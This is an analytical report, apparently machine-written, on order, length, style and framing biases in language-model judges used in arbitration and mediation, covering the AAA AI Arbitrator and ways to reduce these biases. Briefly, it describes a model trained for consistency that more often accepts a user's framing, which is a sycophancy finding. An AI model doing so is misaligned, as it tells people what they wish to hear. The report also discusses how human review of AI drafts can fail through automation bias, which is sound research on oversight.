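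The number of arguments had a mixed effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted the separate points in every submission, and all submissions had the same word limit, so this test is distinct from the tests of length bias. The four Qwen judges favoured the side that made more points, which won 55% to 59% of their trials. With Gemini 3 Pro as judge, that side won only 43% to 45%. Eleven of the other fourteen judges slightly favoured the side with more points, but the effect was statistically significant for only one. A solicitor who adds an argument might therefore help the client with one judge model and hurt the client with another.

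These results are uncertain for two reasons. Two research assistants counted the points in 50 submissions and agreed on the number for only one, so it is unclear what the model was counting. Also, Claude averaged 4.3 points per submission and the other advocates averaged 3.5 to 3.8, so a judge that just preferred Claude's writing would appear to prefer extra points.

Submissions that relied mainly on the wording of a law also won more often than those that relied mainly on its purpose. Suttle and Lillis warn against concluding that appeals to purpose are a mistake, because an advocate may fall back on them when the wording is unfavourable. Still, GPT-5.1, the most successful advocate, made purpose its main argument in only about 36% of submissions, compared with 55% to 66% for the others.

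### The last word in a debate

In legal submissions and debates, the side that goes last can often answer the other. Liu and colleagues, whose tests of labels appeared earlier, also tested whether GPT-3.5 favours the closing side. They selected 1,300 online debates so that the audience had favoured the closing side in exactly half. GPT-3.5 chose the closing side in 63% to 67% of the debates for which it gave a usable verdict, depending on the labels.

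This is an effect of speaking last, which differs from an effect of appearing second in the prompt. The last speaker can rebut everything without being rebutted, which may be a real advantage on the merits. The researchers could not swap the speeches, because a rebuttal makes no sense before the argument it rebuts. Balancing the debates by the audience's vote removes much of this problem, but a model might still give a strong closing argument more weight than the audience did.

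Liu and colleagues also varied the order in which the final question named the two sides, without changing the debate itself. GPT-3.5 favoured whichever side was named second, and they report the same tendency in GPT-4. The order of the names can therefore matter by itself, at least in those older models. The newer study of legal arguments reversed the arguments and the names together, so that reversal can't separate the two effects.

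### Do human judges do the same?

People are also sensitive to order, and legal training does not remove the effect. In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) tested 120 people in Poland: 40 criminal court judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Everyone read summaries of the same six real criminal cases. Each summary had an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and the researchers varied which came first.

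Participants thought the defendant more likely to be guilty when the incriminating part came last. On a scale from 0 to 1, the order shifted the judges' ratings by 0.14 on average, the prosecutors' by 0.12, the attorneys' by 0.08 and the lay participants' by 0.21. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, but with so few prosecutors and attorneys, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The participants worked at home from printed booklets, so nobody could check that they read the parts in the intended order, but the order effect appeared again when psychology students did the task under supervision.

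The overview in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* reports that most studies of evidence order in people also found that the latest evidence had the most influence, though some found the opposite. It also describes work in which evidence was more persuasive in chronological or story order than in random order. A party that presents events in sequence may therefore gain an advantage whether it goes first or last.

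*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on English translations of the same six cases, with 720 trials for each model. The models rated guilt from 1 to 10, as the people had. In some trials, they also gave an interim rating after the first part. The table shows how much higher the final rating was when the incriminating part came last.

| | Final rating only | With an interim rating |
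|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |

GPT-4o was about as sensitive to order as the people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less so. The interim rating increased the gap in all three groups. It pushed people's final ratings further in the direction of whichever part came last, whereas it raised GPT-4o's final ratings regardless of the order. A tribunal that asked a model for a provisional view after the claimant's submission might therefore unintentionally strengthen the effect of order.

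Changing the instructions did not remove the effect in either model. Asking GPT-4o to reason carefully reduced it somewhat, while telling GPT-5.2 to be prepared to justify its rating roughly doubled it.

These are shifts in a rating, so they can't be compared directly with a reversal rate, which measures how often the winner changes. A half-point shift changes the outcome only when the rating is already close to the threshold. The material also came from a single summary of the evidence rather than opposing arguments from two parties.

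The two legal studies also differ on the direction of the effect. The people and both GPT models gave more weight to what came last, but some judges of the 15 appeals favoured the first party, others favoured the second, and GPT-5.1 hardly favoured either. The different tasks may explain this, since rating guilt involves combining pieces of evidence, whereas deciding an appeal involves choosing between two readings of the law.

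Suttle and Lillis call for a comparison with senior lawyers and judges, who would otherwise make such decisions. We can't say whether a reversal rate of 11% or 18% is better or worse than a court's until someone gives human judges the same opposing arguments in both orders.

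## Where do these biases enter real dispute procedures, and who loses by them?

These biases can enter at almost every stage, and they are hardest to detect where an AI analyses the dispute and writes a draft decision that the parties never see. A procedure that puts the same kind of party in the same position in case after case can also make a bias consistently favour or harm that kind of party. People who appear once, write their own submissions or write in a second language probably have the most to lose. This is an inference from the experiments described earlier, none of which measured losses in a working procedure.

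### A $10,000 claim before the AI Arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private arbitration in the United States, launched the AI Arbitrator, a service that both sides must agree to use. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) reported in May that it covered two-party construction disputes with claims of up to $25,000 and no live witnesses. In its briefing *Arbitration* (2026), the law firm Dechert expected the service to expand to other types of dispute later in the year.

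Suppose a builder claims $10,000 from a homeowner for the last instalment on a kitchen, and she refuses to pay because the cabinets don't fit. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), the builder files a brief overview of the dispute and pays $2,500. The homeowner has ten business days to agree to the procedure and may add a brief response. The builder then submits his arguments and evidence, she submits hers, and he may reply. The rules set no page limit. She gets a second submission only if she makes a counterclaim, which costs another $2,500. She may use that submission only to answer what he wrote about the counterclaim.

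According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the AI first summarizes each side's claims, exhibits and law, and the parties check the result. It then summarizes the case, with a timeline and a list of key issues, and the parties can comment on this too. After a human arbitrator reviews this material, the AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award, which the arbitrator revises and issues. The parties do not see the AI's analysis or its draft.

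| Stage | Presentation biases that could act | What the parties see |
|---|---|---|
| Overview and brief response | Framing, because the builder describes the dispute first | Everything |
| Submissions and reply | Length, layout and AI drafting, if the parties differ in them | Everything |
| AI summaries | Framing, in how the AI words the facts and issues | The summaries |
| AI analysis of the issues | Order, length, style and framing | Nothing |
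| AI draft award | The same, plus any leaning already in the analysis | Nothing |
| Human decision | Reliance on the draft | The final award |

The rules set the order in which the parties file, but not the order in which the AI reads the filings. If it reads them chronologically, the builder's text comes first and last and the homeowner's comes in the middle, where text tends to influence a language model least. If it compares the two sides issue by issue, the filing order may matter much less.

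The summaries could reduce some biases, because the AI restates both accounts in its own words, which evens out differences in layout and fluency. They could also introduce a framing effect. "Did the homeowner wrongly withhold payment?" and "Did the builder complete the work?" may both describe the kitchen dispute accurately, but the first directs attention to the homeowner's conduct and the second to the builder's. The lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise clients not to treat the checking stage as a formality. A homeowner without a lawyer would probably correct a wrong date, but she might let an unfavourable question pass because nothing in it is false.

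### What can the human arbitrator catch?

The American Arbitration Association has described the division of labour between the AI and the human arbitrator in different ways. Its rules call the AI's output a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator reviews and finalizes, while its public page describes the AI as mainly a tool for analysis and summary. The association's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution* says explicitly that the AI does substantive legal analysis and proposes outcomes, and that this influence on the arbitrator is intentional.

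Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when it contains errors. An arbitrator who starts from a finished draft may check the draft's reasoning instead of deciding the case. The timetable adds some pressure, since the award is normally due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

Even a careful arbitrator could miss the effect of order or wording. The American Arbitration Association promises in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* that an experienced arbitrator will check every output for logic, fairness and legal soundness. But the legal expert in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study found that two conflicting AI answers can both be soundly reasoned. In a close case, a draft for the builder and a draft for the homeowner could both pass such a check, and the arbitrator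 sees only one.

A dissatisfied party would have little basis for a court challenge. She has never seen the draft, so she can't compare it with the award, and after the award the arbitrator may correct only clerical, typographical and calculation errors. According to the National Law Review, no court had ruled by May 2026 on whether an award from such a process is enforceable. The law firm Gowling WLG mentions a request to a US court to set aside one of the association's awards on the ground that the arbitrator had "outsourced" his role to AI. Such a complaint concerns how far the arbitrator relied on the AI, and a court could decide it without finding out whether the AI's answer depended on the order of the submissions.

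### What has the association published about bias?

The association reports that the AI Arbitrator resolves disputes 20% to 25% faster than ordinary documents-only arbitration and costs 35% to 45% less.

The American Arbitration Association's publications on bias mostly state principles and describe oversight. Its *AI Governance at the AAA* includes mitigating bias among the aims of system design, and a governance committee oversees the model's outputs. Its *AI Arbitrator: Trust by Design* refers to rigorous testing and to feedback from arbitrators in a pilot. None of these statements comes with a reversal rate, a test with padded submissions or a count of how often arbitrators overturn the draft's outcome. A party considering the service could look for such figures in the association's technical overview and release notes, or ask for them.

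Published tests of general-purpose models are a poor guide to how the association's system behaves. The news digest Briefly quotes an article in The Verge reporting that the system runs on OpenAI's models. Even if that is right, swapping the parties in the test with opposing legal arguments changed between 14% and 58% of verdicts, depending on which OpenAI model was used. The association also developed its system with more than 1,500 past construction awards and its own instructions, which could have made it more or less stable.

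The American Arbitration Association's leaders think it is important for parties to feel that the system understands them. In *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its president, Bridget McCormack, cites research in which people who felt heard were more willing to accept a decision against them. That is a real benefit, but it makes acceptance a bad measure of bias. For example, a homeowner in a dispute with a builder may confirm that the AI has summarized her account correctly without knowing how it will weigh her account against the builder's.

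### The Resolution Simulator

A related product gives one party far more control over presentation. In March, the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced the Resolution Simulator as a tool that uses the AI Arbitrator's reasoning to produce a non-binding decision. According to the association's *Resolution Simulator* page, a single party uploads material for both sides and receives an analysis and a simulated decision. No human arbitrator takes part. The association described the tool as "launching in August" for commercial and construction disputes.

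The association calls the tool neutral by design, but the AI can be neutral only in how it treats what it receives. If the builder uploads his own ten-page submission and a half-page version of the homeowner's case, he controls the length, style and framing of both. He may also leave out her photographs, either because he wants to win the simulation or because he has never seen them. The forecast is then likely to be too favourable to him, which could lead him to reject a reasonable settlement.

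The simulator could be more valuable to a careful user as a way to practise. Dechert suggests using it for a trial run of a party's dispute package, and advises parties to write for "AI readability", with clear headings, exhibits in a logical sequence and concise statements. Much of this advice would help a human reader too. But a party could also write several versions with the same facts and arguments, and file whichever does best in the simulator.

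An invented example shows how much this might help. Suppose the builder writes ten versions that are equally strong on the merits, and their chances of success vary randomly around 50%, with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The best of the ten would on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so he would gain nearly eight points. He would have to test each version many times to find the best one, because a single simulated decision reveals little about a probability. Eight points is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a likely gain. Only a party with time, money and a reason to expect more disputes of the same kind would try this.

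### When the same side always stands in the same place

The claimant always files first, so an order effect can consistently favour either claimants or respondents. If chance decided which submission the AI read first, builders and homeowners would each gain in some cases and lose in others, and the effect need not favour anyone in the long run.

Suppose a company brings 200 evenly matched claims a year, each for $10,000, before a judge model that gives the first-placed party 55% of its verdicts. If the company's submission always comes first, it wins 110 cases a year instead of 100 and collects an extra $100,000. Ten of its opponents lose $10,000 each because of the order, and none of them can know it, because each sees only one verdict. Even the company would need nearly 800 verdicts for a good chance of telling 55% from 50%, but it could collect them within four years.

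The bias could just as well run the other way. Several judge models in the legal-argument test favoured the second party, and with one of those the same company would lose ten cases a year. A company that noticed could change how it drafts, or take its disputes elsewhere. A homeowner with only one case has no later case in which to adapt if the bias hurts her, or to benefit again if it helps her.

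The right to reply is also one-sided. The builder, as claimant, always has it, while the homeowner gets a limited version only if he has a counterclaim worth making and pays to bring it. Giving the claimant a reply makes sense because he usually has to prove his case and may need to answer a defence he didn't anticipate. But if a judge model gives too much weight to the last argument, as GPT-3.5 did in online debates, the rule would favour claimants in every case without a counterclaim.

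Length and style also differ systematically between the parties, whoever files first. A company that files often can spread the cost of a good template over hundreds of disputes. Its submissions will have the same headings, sequence of exhibits and perhaps AI-assisted prose, so any preference the model has for those features will help the company every time. Swapping the order of the submissions would not remove that advantage.

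### People who write for themselves or in a second language

The evidence about these parties is indirect because it comes from tests that did not use opposing submissions. Those tests found that language models preferred headings, AI-written text and English, or gave language learners lower ratings.

We can reasonably infer that a homeowner who writes her own account in imperfect English would do worse than a builder with the same evidence and a lawyer. Her disadvantages might add up, or they might largely be the same disadvantage measured in different ways. The AI summaries could remove part of her disadvantage. She could also ask a chatbot to tidy her account, but it might change a fact without her noticing.

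The rules can disadvantage a party whatever the AI's preferences. The AI and the human arbitrator consider only what a party includes in its formal submissions. If a homeowner puts her best points in the brief response at the start and doesn't select that document again later, both may disregard it. If she files no submission, the case still goes ahead, and the AI may receive only the builder's argument. In the one-sided tests described earlier, small models were usually swayed by such an argument, while some large ones rarely were.

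Gorer is concerned about a two-tier system, in which expensive disputes get extensive human deliberation and cheap ones go to AI. The $25,000 cap fits that pattern. But Gorer also notes that lower costs could open arbitration to individuals and small businesses who now give up their claims. For a claimant, this can easily outweigh a modest bias. If a fair hearing would give the builder a 60% chance of $10,000 and the AI's bias cuts it to 55%, his claim is still worth $5,500, or $3,000 after the filing fee, compared with nothing if he abandons it. A respondent gets no such benefit, because an abandoned claim would have cost her nothing. She can protect herself by refusing the procedure, provided she understands what she is being asked to agree to.

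The same questions will arise outside construction. *The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution*, by Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, describes how online procedures, with and without AI, have spread from e-commerce to small claims, family and eviction cases. In an eviction case, the landlord has typically filed many times before and the tenant never has.

### Ninety-nine customers against a company

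Some differences between judge models are unrelated to presentation. In Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, Federico Ast, William George and Robert Dean describe a test on 99 real disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, over matters such as unauthorized withdrawals and failed transfers. Lemon sends some such disputes to Kleros, a platform where randomly selected members of the public act as jurors. The researchers gave the models the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors.

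| Judge model | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

The human jurors' results were closer to those of Claude Opus 4.7. When the researchers switched to Opus 4.8, eleven verdicts changed, ten in favour of the company and one in favour of the customer. If each change were equally likely to favour either side, a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 85 times. Some individual changes may be ordinary variation between runs, but that alone is unlikely to explain why nearly all of them favoured the company.

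Ast and colleagues trace the change to the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and the company produced no evidence that he had authorized it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 also judged the company's defence weak, but held that the customer had to prove his claim and had not done so.

The models disagreed about the merits, and we can't tell from the totals which was right. If most of the customers had weak claims, three wins might be closer to the truth than 14. The article goes too far when it concludes that models can have opposite leanings, because both sided with the company in at least 85 of the 99 cases. The test does show that the choice of model can matter a great deal to customers, and that a routine update can take away most of their wins.

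Running each case in both orders would not correct a judge model that holds customers to a stricter standard of proof than the rules require. It would cancel any advantage of being presented first, but the model would apply the same strict standard both times. The model could have a reversal rate of zero and still decide too many cases for the company.

Ast and colleagues point out that a company could write the model most favourable to it into its standard contract. Under the association's rules, a party can object to the human arbitrator for reasons such as bias. The association then removes that arbitrator, and the AI Arbitrator appoints another. The rules don't specify an AI model or version, and they give parties no comparable way to object to one.

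Ast founded and runs Kleros, George directs its research and Dean sits on its supervisory board. The article recommends large panels of models, which resemble the crowdsourced juries that Kleros already offers. The researchers have shared their data, so others can check the counts, but nobody without a stake in the result appears to have repeated the test.

### When the AI mediates instead of deciding

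A mediator helps the parties reach an agreement but cannot impose one. Bias in an AI mediator would therefore show in what it tells each side about their chances and in the terms it suggests, rather than in a verdict.

Suppose an AI mediator estimates the builder's chance of winning his $10,000 claim at 60% when it reads the homeowner's account first, and at 65% when it reads the builder's first. The claim's expected value, which is the chance multiplied by the amount, rises from $6,000 to $6,500, and the suggested settlement rises by the same $500.

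Neither party would have much reason to object to a settlement of $6,000 or $6,500. If the builder's true chance of winning $10,000 is 60%, and each side would have to spend another $1,000 to get a decision, he does better by accepting anything above $5,000 and she does better by paying anything up to $7,000. Over 100 such disputes, a five-point bias in verdicts would cost five homeowners $10,000 each, while the same bias in mediation would cost 100 homeowners $500 each. The total is the same, but a test that counts changes of winner would not detect the mediator's bias.

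Hale and Gratch tested an AI mediator in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, published in September 2026. In the experiment, 164 people played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, always played by GPT-4o, wanted a refund, and each side had posted a bad review of the other. Each dispute had an AI mediator, an inexperienced human mediator or no mediator. The AI mediator read the conversation after every message and also had information on how much each side cared about the refund, the reviews and an apology. A small version of GPT-5 rated the need to step in from one to ten, and the full GPT-5 wrote a message if the rating was above seven.

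The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. It often proposed concrete terms, such as a full refund if the buyer returned the jersey and paid for shipping. Human mediators were more likely to remark that both sides would have to compromise. Hale and Gratch note that the AI's approach is closer to evaluative mediation, in which the mediator proposes solutions as well as helping people talk. Proposing terms also gives bias more opportunity to affect the outcome, because the AI has to choose details such as which side pays for shipping.

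The sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, though another model rated them, and its labels for fear and sadness barely matched those of human readers. Disputes ended without agreement 47% of the time with the AI, 58% with a human mediator and 54% with no mediator, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

Hale and Gratch did not test whether order or length affected the AI's suggestions. When the two sides' priorities left more room for trade-offs, the AI's advantage over human mediators grew for both sides, but the increase was statistically significant only for the sellers. The estimates for the two sides were similar and the study was small, so this is not evidence that the AI favoured sellers. The human sellers also faced buyers whose messages were all written by a language model. If AI mediators share the preference for AI-written text found in other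 tests, the sellers would have been at a disadvantage that the experiment could not detect.

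## Which remedies work, and what do they leave in place?

Judging every case in both orders is the best available remedy for the effect of order, because each party then appears first once and second once. The remedies for length, style and framing are weaker, and researchers have hardly tested them on opposing submissions. Some remedies reduce one bias but strengthen another.

### Judging in both orders

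The tribunal runs the case twice, once with the landlord's submission first and once with the tenant's, and keeps the verdict only if the same party wins both times. In Xu and colleagues' formula, the advantage of appearing first (κ) goes to the landlord in one run and the tenant in the other. The advantage of a longer or more polished text (c·x) stays with the same party in both runs, so a consistent verdict can still be biased by length or polish.

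A single swap also misses some random variation. If every run of a case is a coin toss, the two verdicts agree half the time, so on average half of such cases will pass as consistent.

*Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking* (Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues, 2025) repeated comparisons of search results and chatbot answers up to 12 times in each order and took the majority verdict, which was more accurate than swapping the order once. For nearly every pair, at least one order gave the same verdict all 12 times. The paper suggests that in this order the model's preference and its position bias favour the same text, while in the other order they conflict and the verdict varies.

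This pattern let them stop as soon as one text was ahead. Suppose the landlord wins all three runs in which he is first. When the tenant is first, she wins two runs and he wins the third. He leads 4 to 2, so the procedure stops. The procedure matched the accuracy of 24 runs with an average of 3 to 9 runs, depending on the model and task, but a tribunal might still hesitate to decide a case on a lead of 4 to 2.

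Averaging takes the mean of the model's probabilities from the two orders. Suppose the model gives the landlord a 69% chance of winning when his submission comes first and 45% when it comes second. The two verdicts conflict, but the average is 57%, so he wins. If order adds the same amount, κ, to one side and then to the other, the average is above 50% exactly when the model prefers his submission apart from the effect of position.

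*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares averaging a model's verdict probabilities across both orders with combining the two finished verdicts. On RewardBench, averaging first raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 56.7% to 73.1%. The whole gain came from cases where the two orders produced conflicting verdicts, because the methods agree on the rest. In a similar comparison, GPT-4o gained less than one percentage point. Some providers do not disclose verdict probabilities, but a tribunal can estimate them by running each order several times.

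Researchers are also looking for ways to avoid the second run. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a simple statistical model to predict whether a judge model's verdict would change if the order were swapped, based on the judge's internal signals during a single run. This could save money across millions of chatbot comparisons. For a single dispute, a second run is easier and doesn't require access to the model's internals.

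### When the two verdicts conflict

Treating conflicting verdicts as a tie works for ranking chatbots, because each answer can get half a point. But a dispute over a deposit still needs an outcome, because somebody has to receive the money.

In Suttle and Lillis's test, GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning had a reversal rate of 17%. At that rate, 17 cases in 100 would have no verdict after a swap. Suppose each is a landlord's claim to keep £600 of a deposit, and the landlord has to prove the damage.

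The tribunal could send the 17 cases to a human arbitrator. At two hours per case, this takes 34 hours instead of the 200 needed for all 100. The arbitrator should not see either of the model's drafts, because they could influence the decision. Order affects people too, so the tribunal should also vary which submission the arbitrator reads first.

It could instead apply the burden of proof and rule against all 17 landlords. This takes no extra work, but it misuses the burden of proof, which decides cases where the evidence is evenly balanced. A model can contradict itself even when the evidence clearly favors one side.

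De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, show how much this depends on the model. They had two versions of Google's Gemma 4 compare 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had rated for quality. When people saw little difference between the arguments, the smaller model reversed itself in 35.1% of pairs and the larger one in 16.6%. When people strongly preferred one argument, the rates were 22.7% and 2.6%. Many landlords would lose clear cases because the smaller model was poor. At 58%, the highest reversal rate that Suttle and Lillis found, 58 landlords in 100 would lose automatically.

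A third option is to propose that each side take £300. If one party in each case deserves the full £600, this sends £300 to the wrong party in all 17 cases, or £5,100 in total. Picking winners at random would send £600 to the wrong party in about half the cases, for the same total on average. Splitting spreads the loss more evenly, but it rewards a party with a weak case for making the dispute confusing. It is easier to defend if either side can refuse it, and it is no use in an eviction.

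Human review is therefore the safest of the three, but the other 83 verdicts can still be wrong. On the pairs of arguments that people found hardest to separate, the consistent verdicts of both Gemma models matched people's preferences only 55% to 57% of the time.

### Soumik's nine strategies

Soumik compared nine strategies, including a basic prompt. In the most successful one, the model scored both answers on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, reasoned step by step and gave a verdict. It then repeated this with the answers swapped, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie.

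The table shows agreement with people's verdicts on 400 MT-Bench pairs. The last column gives the length bias score under the combined strategy, with the score under the basic prompt in brackets.

| Judge model | Basic prompt | Swap only | Reasoning only | Combined | Length bias, combined (basic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% | +0.14 (−0.12) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% | +0.36 (+0.24) |
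| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | +0.56 (+0.44) |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% | +0.28 (−0.04) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% | +0.32 (+0.40) |

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 11.5 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 7.5, and both gains remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly changed. The scoring criteria alone made little difference to any model.

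Some of the improvement would not carry over to disputes. People had called 24% of the pairs ties, so a judge model could gain by calling more ties. Gemini 2.5 Flash called ties in 4% of pairs with the basic prompt and 16% with the combined strategy. Claude called fewer ties than before, so its gain has a different source. On LLMBar, where one answer is always better, the combined strategy lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%, while reasoning alone raised Claude's from 74% to 87%.

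The combined strategy also shifted four of the five models towards favouring longer text. A tribunal that adopted it to reduce order bias could therefore help the party with the longer submission.

A judge model can often agree with people and still treat one party unfairly. Suppose two models each agree with human arbitrators in 70 tenancy disputes out of 100. One makes 15 errors against landlords and 15 against tenants, while the other makes all 30 against tenants. The human verdicts may also be biased, and copying those biases would raise a model's agreement rate.

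### Instructions and written reasoning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to ignore order, length and style, but there is little evidence that this is enough. GPT-4 reversed many of its verdicts despite the warnings in Zheng and colleagues' prompt, and models in *Fairness or Fluency?* favoured English despite similar instructions. Soumik recommends telling judge models to disregard formatting, but did not test the instruction.

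Studies disagree about whether written reasoning reduces these biases. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that turning on a small Qwen 3 model's reasoning mode raised the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the two answers were swapped from 83% to 91%. In a test where the wrong answer was made wordier, reasoning raised consistency from 74% to 83%. Reasoning took less than twice as much computation.

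Wang, Zhang and Choi asked models without a reasoning mode to explain briefly before giving a verdict. In pairwise comparisons on RewardBench, this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 90.5% to 88.6% but raised that of Llama 3.1 8B from 68.6% to 74.2%. Asking for an explanation also made severe position bias more common. They found that a model's probabilities concentrate on one verdict after it has written an explanation, which leaves less information for averaging to use.

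These results fit the earlier pattern, in which built-in reasoning modes did better than requested explanations. A tribunal will usually want written reasons anyway, so it should test its model with the exact prompt it plans to use.

Specific criteria may help more when the task is to apply a rule. On safety questions, detailed criteria raised the small Qwen model's accuracy from 84% to 95%, compared with 88% when the model used reasoning. On mathematics and coding questions, they barely helped. The question of whether a lease allows a deduction is arguably closer to the safety questions, since both involve applying written rules.

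### Separate scores and panels

Pointwise scoring, in which the model scores each answer separately, removes the effect of order completely but produces ties. When models scored RewardBench answers from 1 to 9, GPT-4o gave both answers in a pair the same score 17% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 35% of the time. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, broke these ties and picked the better answer about 70% of the time.

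GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared the answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but the smaller Llama model did better with separate scores (79.3% against 74.2%). A tribunal using a strong model would therefore lose some accuracy by scoring submissions separately, along with the chance to notice what one submission leaves out. Separate scoring might be more useful as a check on the direct comparison. If the party that wins the comparison gets the lower score, a person should look at the case.

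A panel of different models can cancel biases that its members do not share. It is a poor remedy for biases they do share. Suppose three models each rule for the more polished of two equally strong submissions 60% of the time, independently of one another. A majority of the panel will then do so about 65% of the time:

3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ = 0.648

Voting among models amplifies any preference they share. This is a realistic concern for layout because four of Soumik's five models clearly preferred headings and lists. Position bias is more likely to cancel out, since different models favor different positions, but swapping the order of the two sides deals with it more directly.

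Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to draw ten judge models towards their common ranking of chatbots. This raised the judges' average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They warn that if most judges favour wordy answers, the consensus will too, and the method could reinforce that bias. A judge that was already unusually accurate could also become slightly worse.

### Training for consistent verdicts

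A developer can also train a model to give the same verdict in both orders. In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed a model each pair of answers in both orders and rewarded it only if it chose the right answer both times. If they had rewarded consistency alone, the model could also have earned the reward by choosing the wrong answer both times.

A verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders. By this measure, Llama 3.3 70B's score on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons, rose from 48.6% to 60.0%. The measure does not separate gains in consistency from gains in judgment. *J4R* (2025) likewise links the two orders during training, and reports higher consistency and accuracy than when they are used as separate training examples. *FairJudge* (2026) extends the idea by rewarding verdicts that stay stable across evaluation settings.

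These methods are hard to apply to disputes because training needs a known right answer. Whitehouse and colleagues created known right answers by deliberately producing worse alternatives, for instance by having a model respond to a distorted version of the request. A developer could remove the key evidence from a submission, but this would mostly produce clear cases, and order matters most in close ones.

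Training can also make verdicts more consistent without making them better. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained the smaller Gemma model on 156 moral dilemmas from classic novels. The model wrote competing arguments and compared them in both orders, and the winning arguments earned a reward. After training, swapping the options in difficult moral choices changed 6.6% of its verdicts, down from 14.3%.

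Other results got worse. The model accepted the user's framing in 7.5% of replies to requests for advice, up from 5.2%, and its accuracy in identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The improvement in consistency did not carry over even to the related task of judging the pairs of arguments described earlier, where the trained model failed to reach a consistent verdict on 47.3% of pairs, up from 33.5% before training.

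Adding four selected examples to the prompt, without training the model, further reduced reversals on moral choices, to 2.1%. But with these examples, the model accepted the user's framing in 29% of replies. A tribunal that measured only the reversal rate would have chosen this version.

### Length, style and framing

Swapping the order of the submissions leaves every word intact and gives each party the favored position in turn. Nothing comparable exists for length or style. To exchange lengths, someone would have to cut the landlord's ten pages to one and expand the tenant's one page to ten. Cutting could remove evidence, and expanding could add claims the tenant never made. If the verdict then changed, the tribunal would not know whether length or content had changed it. A statistical correction like AlpacaEval's does not help either, because it adjusts averages rather than single verdicts.

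Page limits keep the difference in length small before the model reads either side. A two-page limit prevents ten pages against one, but it still allows two against half a page. It also doesn't remove the advantage of confident detail, which Zou and colleagues found even between answers of almost equal length. The limit should not cover exhibits, or it would penalize the party with more evidence. A landlord who has to prove the damage, its cause and its cost may also need more space than a tenant who disputes one of these points.

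Both parties can fill in the same form, with questions such as what happened, when, and which exhibit shows it. This removes most differences in layout, and it may prompt a tenant without a lawyer to mention a photograph she would otherwise forget. The answers still differ in writing quality. Neither page limits nor shared forms appear to have been tested with judge models on real disputes.

Rewriting both submissions in one style goes further. Some evidence supports this, as Chen and colleagues greatly reduced one model's self-preference by having another model restyle both answers. But rewriting can change the evidence. Suppose the tenant writes, "I'm almost sure the mark was there when I moved in, because I put the sofa over it." A tidier version might read, "The stain predated the tenancy." This version helps her by removing her doubt, but it also drops the detail about the sofa, which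 a photograph might have confirmed.

When a model rewrote Reddit posts for van Nuenen and Sachdeva, it also made unintended changes to some of them. Even an accurate rewrite can affect the result. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) reworded the rules that judge models had to apply, without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the normal variation between runs. The figure is only indirect evidence about rewriting submissions, because the study reworded rules rather than parties' accounts.

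Rewriting is safer as a test. The tribunal bases its decision on the originals and runs the case again with restyled versions. If the winner changes, either the style or an accidental change in content affected the verdict, and a person can compare the texts to find out which.

A neutral list of issues addresses the framing of the question. Someone who represents neither party writes it, and both parties can comment before the model sees it. The tribunal can also do something close to a swap by asking in some runs whether the landlord may keep the money and in others whether he must return it. This would expose a model that tends to reject whatever statement it receives, as the small models in Elkins and Chun's test did. Neither step affects loaded wording within the submissions.

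### One small claim

In this invented case, a landlord wants to keep £600 of a deposit for a stained carpet, and the tenant says the stain was there when she moved in. The procedure below combines the remedies best supported by evidence or reasoning, though no one has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Bias it addresses | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties fill in the same form, with a two-page limit that excludes exhibits | Layout and large differences in length | Fluency, AI drafting and confident detail |
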